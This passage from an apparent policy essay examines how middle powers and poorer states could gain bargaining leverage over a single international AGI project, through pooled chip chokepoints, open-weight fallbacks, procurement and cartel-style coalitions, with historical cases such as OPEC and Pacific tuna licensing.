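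He proposes a coalition that would demand access to frontier AI in return for continued supplies. He cites Judith Dada's list in *The Economist*: ASML's machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, similarly concludes that Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone and should work with other middle powers.

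These assets already exist, so the coalition could act as soon as its members agreed. Acting would cost little unless Washington retaliated. guywj points out that it would also test whether the members could stay together before they spent $500 billion on a model.

The United States could try to buy off one member at a time. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. Suppose six countries would each gain 20 units by holding out, but at least five must hold out together to withstand American retaliation. Meeting all their demands would cost the United States 120. Offering two of them slightly more than 20 each would leave only four and break the coalition for little more than 40. A country that expected others to leave might accept even less, to avoid being left behind.

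Leicht suggests that members of a joint project commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance, with no right to take it back. In the example, if leaving meant losing a deposit of 40, Washington would have to offer each of the two countries more than 60, which would cost as much as meeting everyone's demands. But governments would need a good deal of trust in one another before paying such a deposit, and EU members did not even wait for one another before signing the Pax Silica declaration.

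### Alternatives that need no coalition

Open-weight models are the cheapest fallback. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Chinese models released in early 2026 came within a few percent of leading American ones at about a tenth of the API price. A government with enough chips and engineers could store such a model now and practise moving essential services to it. Abecassis and colleagues warn that licences can restrict use, as Meta's did for most military purposes, and that governments may stop companies from publishing more dangerous models.

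Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), by Douglas Rediker, recommends "modular sovereignty", in which a country accepts dependence in most layers of AI but keeps a working alternative in a few important ones. Rediker suggests keeping alternatives for hospitals, power grids, ports and defence, where reliability, private data and legal control can matter more than having the best model.

Public purchasing could pay for much of this. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, or 13.6 percent of GDP, and firm orders could help AI suppliers raise money, as early aircraft orders helped Airbus. Buyers might have to accept worse or more expensive systems for some years. Several projects meant to provide alternatives, including the EU's largest AI data centres, won't be ready until 2028, when switching could be harder. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that leaving an established set of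 AI systems costs far more than changing reserve currencies. The strategy suits the EU, Japan or India, while smaller countries would need to combine their orders.

Countries could also turn to China. Forethought argues that American allies have little bargaining power unless they can credibly do so, because China is the only other source of frontier AI. In the extreme case, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Forethought admits that few governments would currently consider this. Japan relies on American troops, so it would be risking its defence as well as its AI supply. Brazil could turn to China more easily and start using Chinese models within months. But a country that moved everything to Chinese AI would depend on China instead. It would gain most by using both American and Chinese AI for as long as both powers allow it.

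### States with no chokepoint

Stanford FSI lists scarce minerals, cheap energy, large markets and valuable local data as things poorer countries may still have to offer, but warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find other sources. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt. It halted exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price of cobalt more than doubled. But many battery makers had already begun using designs without cobalt.

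OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, is the best-known test of whether suppliers can keep acting together. In 1973 its members produced more than half of the world's oil, and buyers had no quick substitute. High prices then encouraged drilling elsewhere and more efficient cars, and by 1985 OPEC's share was below a third. Many members exceeded their quotas. Saudi Arabia supported the price by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day to under 3 million, then gave up, and in 1986 the price roughly halved. Jeff Colgan calculated in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that OPEC's members exceeded their quotas 96 percent of the time between 1982 and 2009.

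Copper exporters did worse. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire produced about a third of the world's copper, but their export cuts in 1974 and 1975 didn't stop the price from falling. Suppliers of copper or data labelling to an AGI project would have the same difficulty, because the project could buy elsewhere and might also use its AI to find substitutes.

Small states have gained leverage where buyers couldn't go elsewhere and cheating was easy to detect. Eight Pacific island countries, including Kiribati, control waters that supply a large share of the world's skipjack tuna. They sell fishing days at a common minimum price and track the boats by satellite. Their income from fishing days rose from about $60 million in 2010 to about $500 million in 2019.

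Poor countries also have leverage because there are so many of them. The project would want nearly every government to accept its training ban, because a single state could host a rival's data centre. UN votes couldn't force the project to do anything, but the 134 members of the Group of 77 could negotiate the terms of good standing together and refuse to sign separately. They could start now with little effort, and ask for fixed prices or a guaranteed share of computing power. The project would probably offer better terms to whoever signed first, so this coalition would be as easy to divide as one of middle powers.

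### What a single project would forbid

Forethought's draft would prohibit some of these strategies and make others much less useful.

| Strategy | Position of a non-member under the draft |
|---|---|
| Data-centre sites for access | Little to offer, since the project's data centres would be in founding countries |
| A joint frontier model | Forbidden without the project's permission |
| Pooled chokepoints | Much weaker, with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany inside the project |
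| Open-weight fallback | Allowed, but without frontier chips or new open models above the threshold, unless the project approved them |
| Alternatives in selected layers | Allowed below the threshold, on older chips |
| Turning to China | Useful only if China stayed outside and defied the ban |
| Minerals, markets and joint refusal | Allowed, unless the project treated an export halt as "other aggressive action" |

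A joint model would fall under the ban almost as soon as training began. The 3 million chips in Leicht's estimate, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would pass the draft's threshold of 10^27 operations in less than a week. Small models for hospitals or ports would remain legal, but they would be the least useful as substitutes for AGI.

Countries would therefore have to use most of their leverage while governments were still negotiating the project. They would need to start building it well before then, since a large data centre takes up to two years and a joint model at least as long. If Stanford FSI is right that leverage may work only once, using it to get a lower price would be a poor choice, because the project could raise the price again later. Model weights stored on a country's own territory, or a treaty rule protecting the country's good standing, would be harder to take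 back.

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have the most leverage just before they joined, when the project still needed their signatures and chip industries. They could refuse to join unless excluded states got better terms. One reason to do so would be that, as junior members, they might one day need the same protection against the United States.
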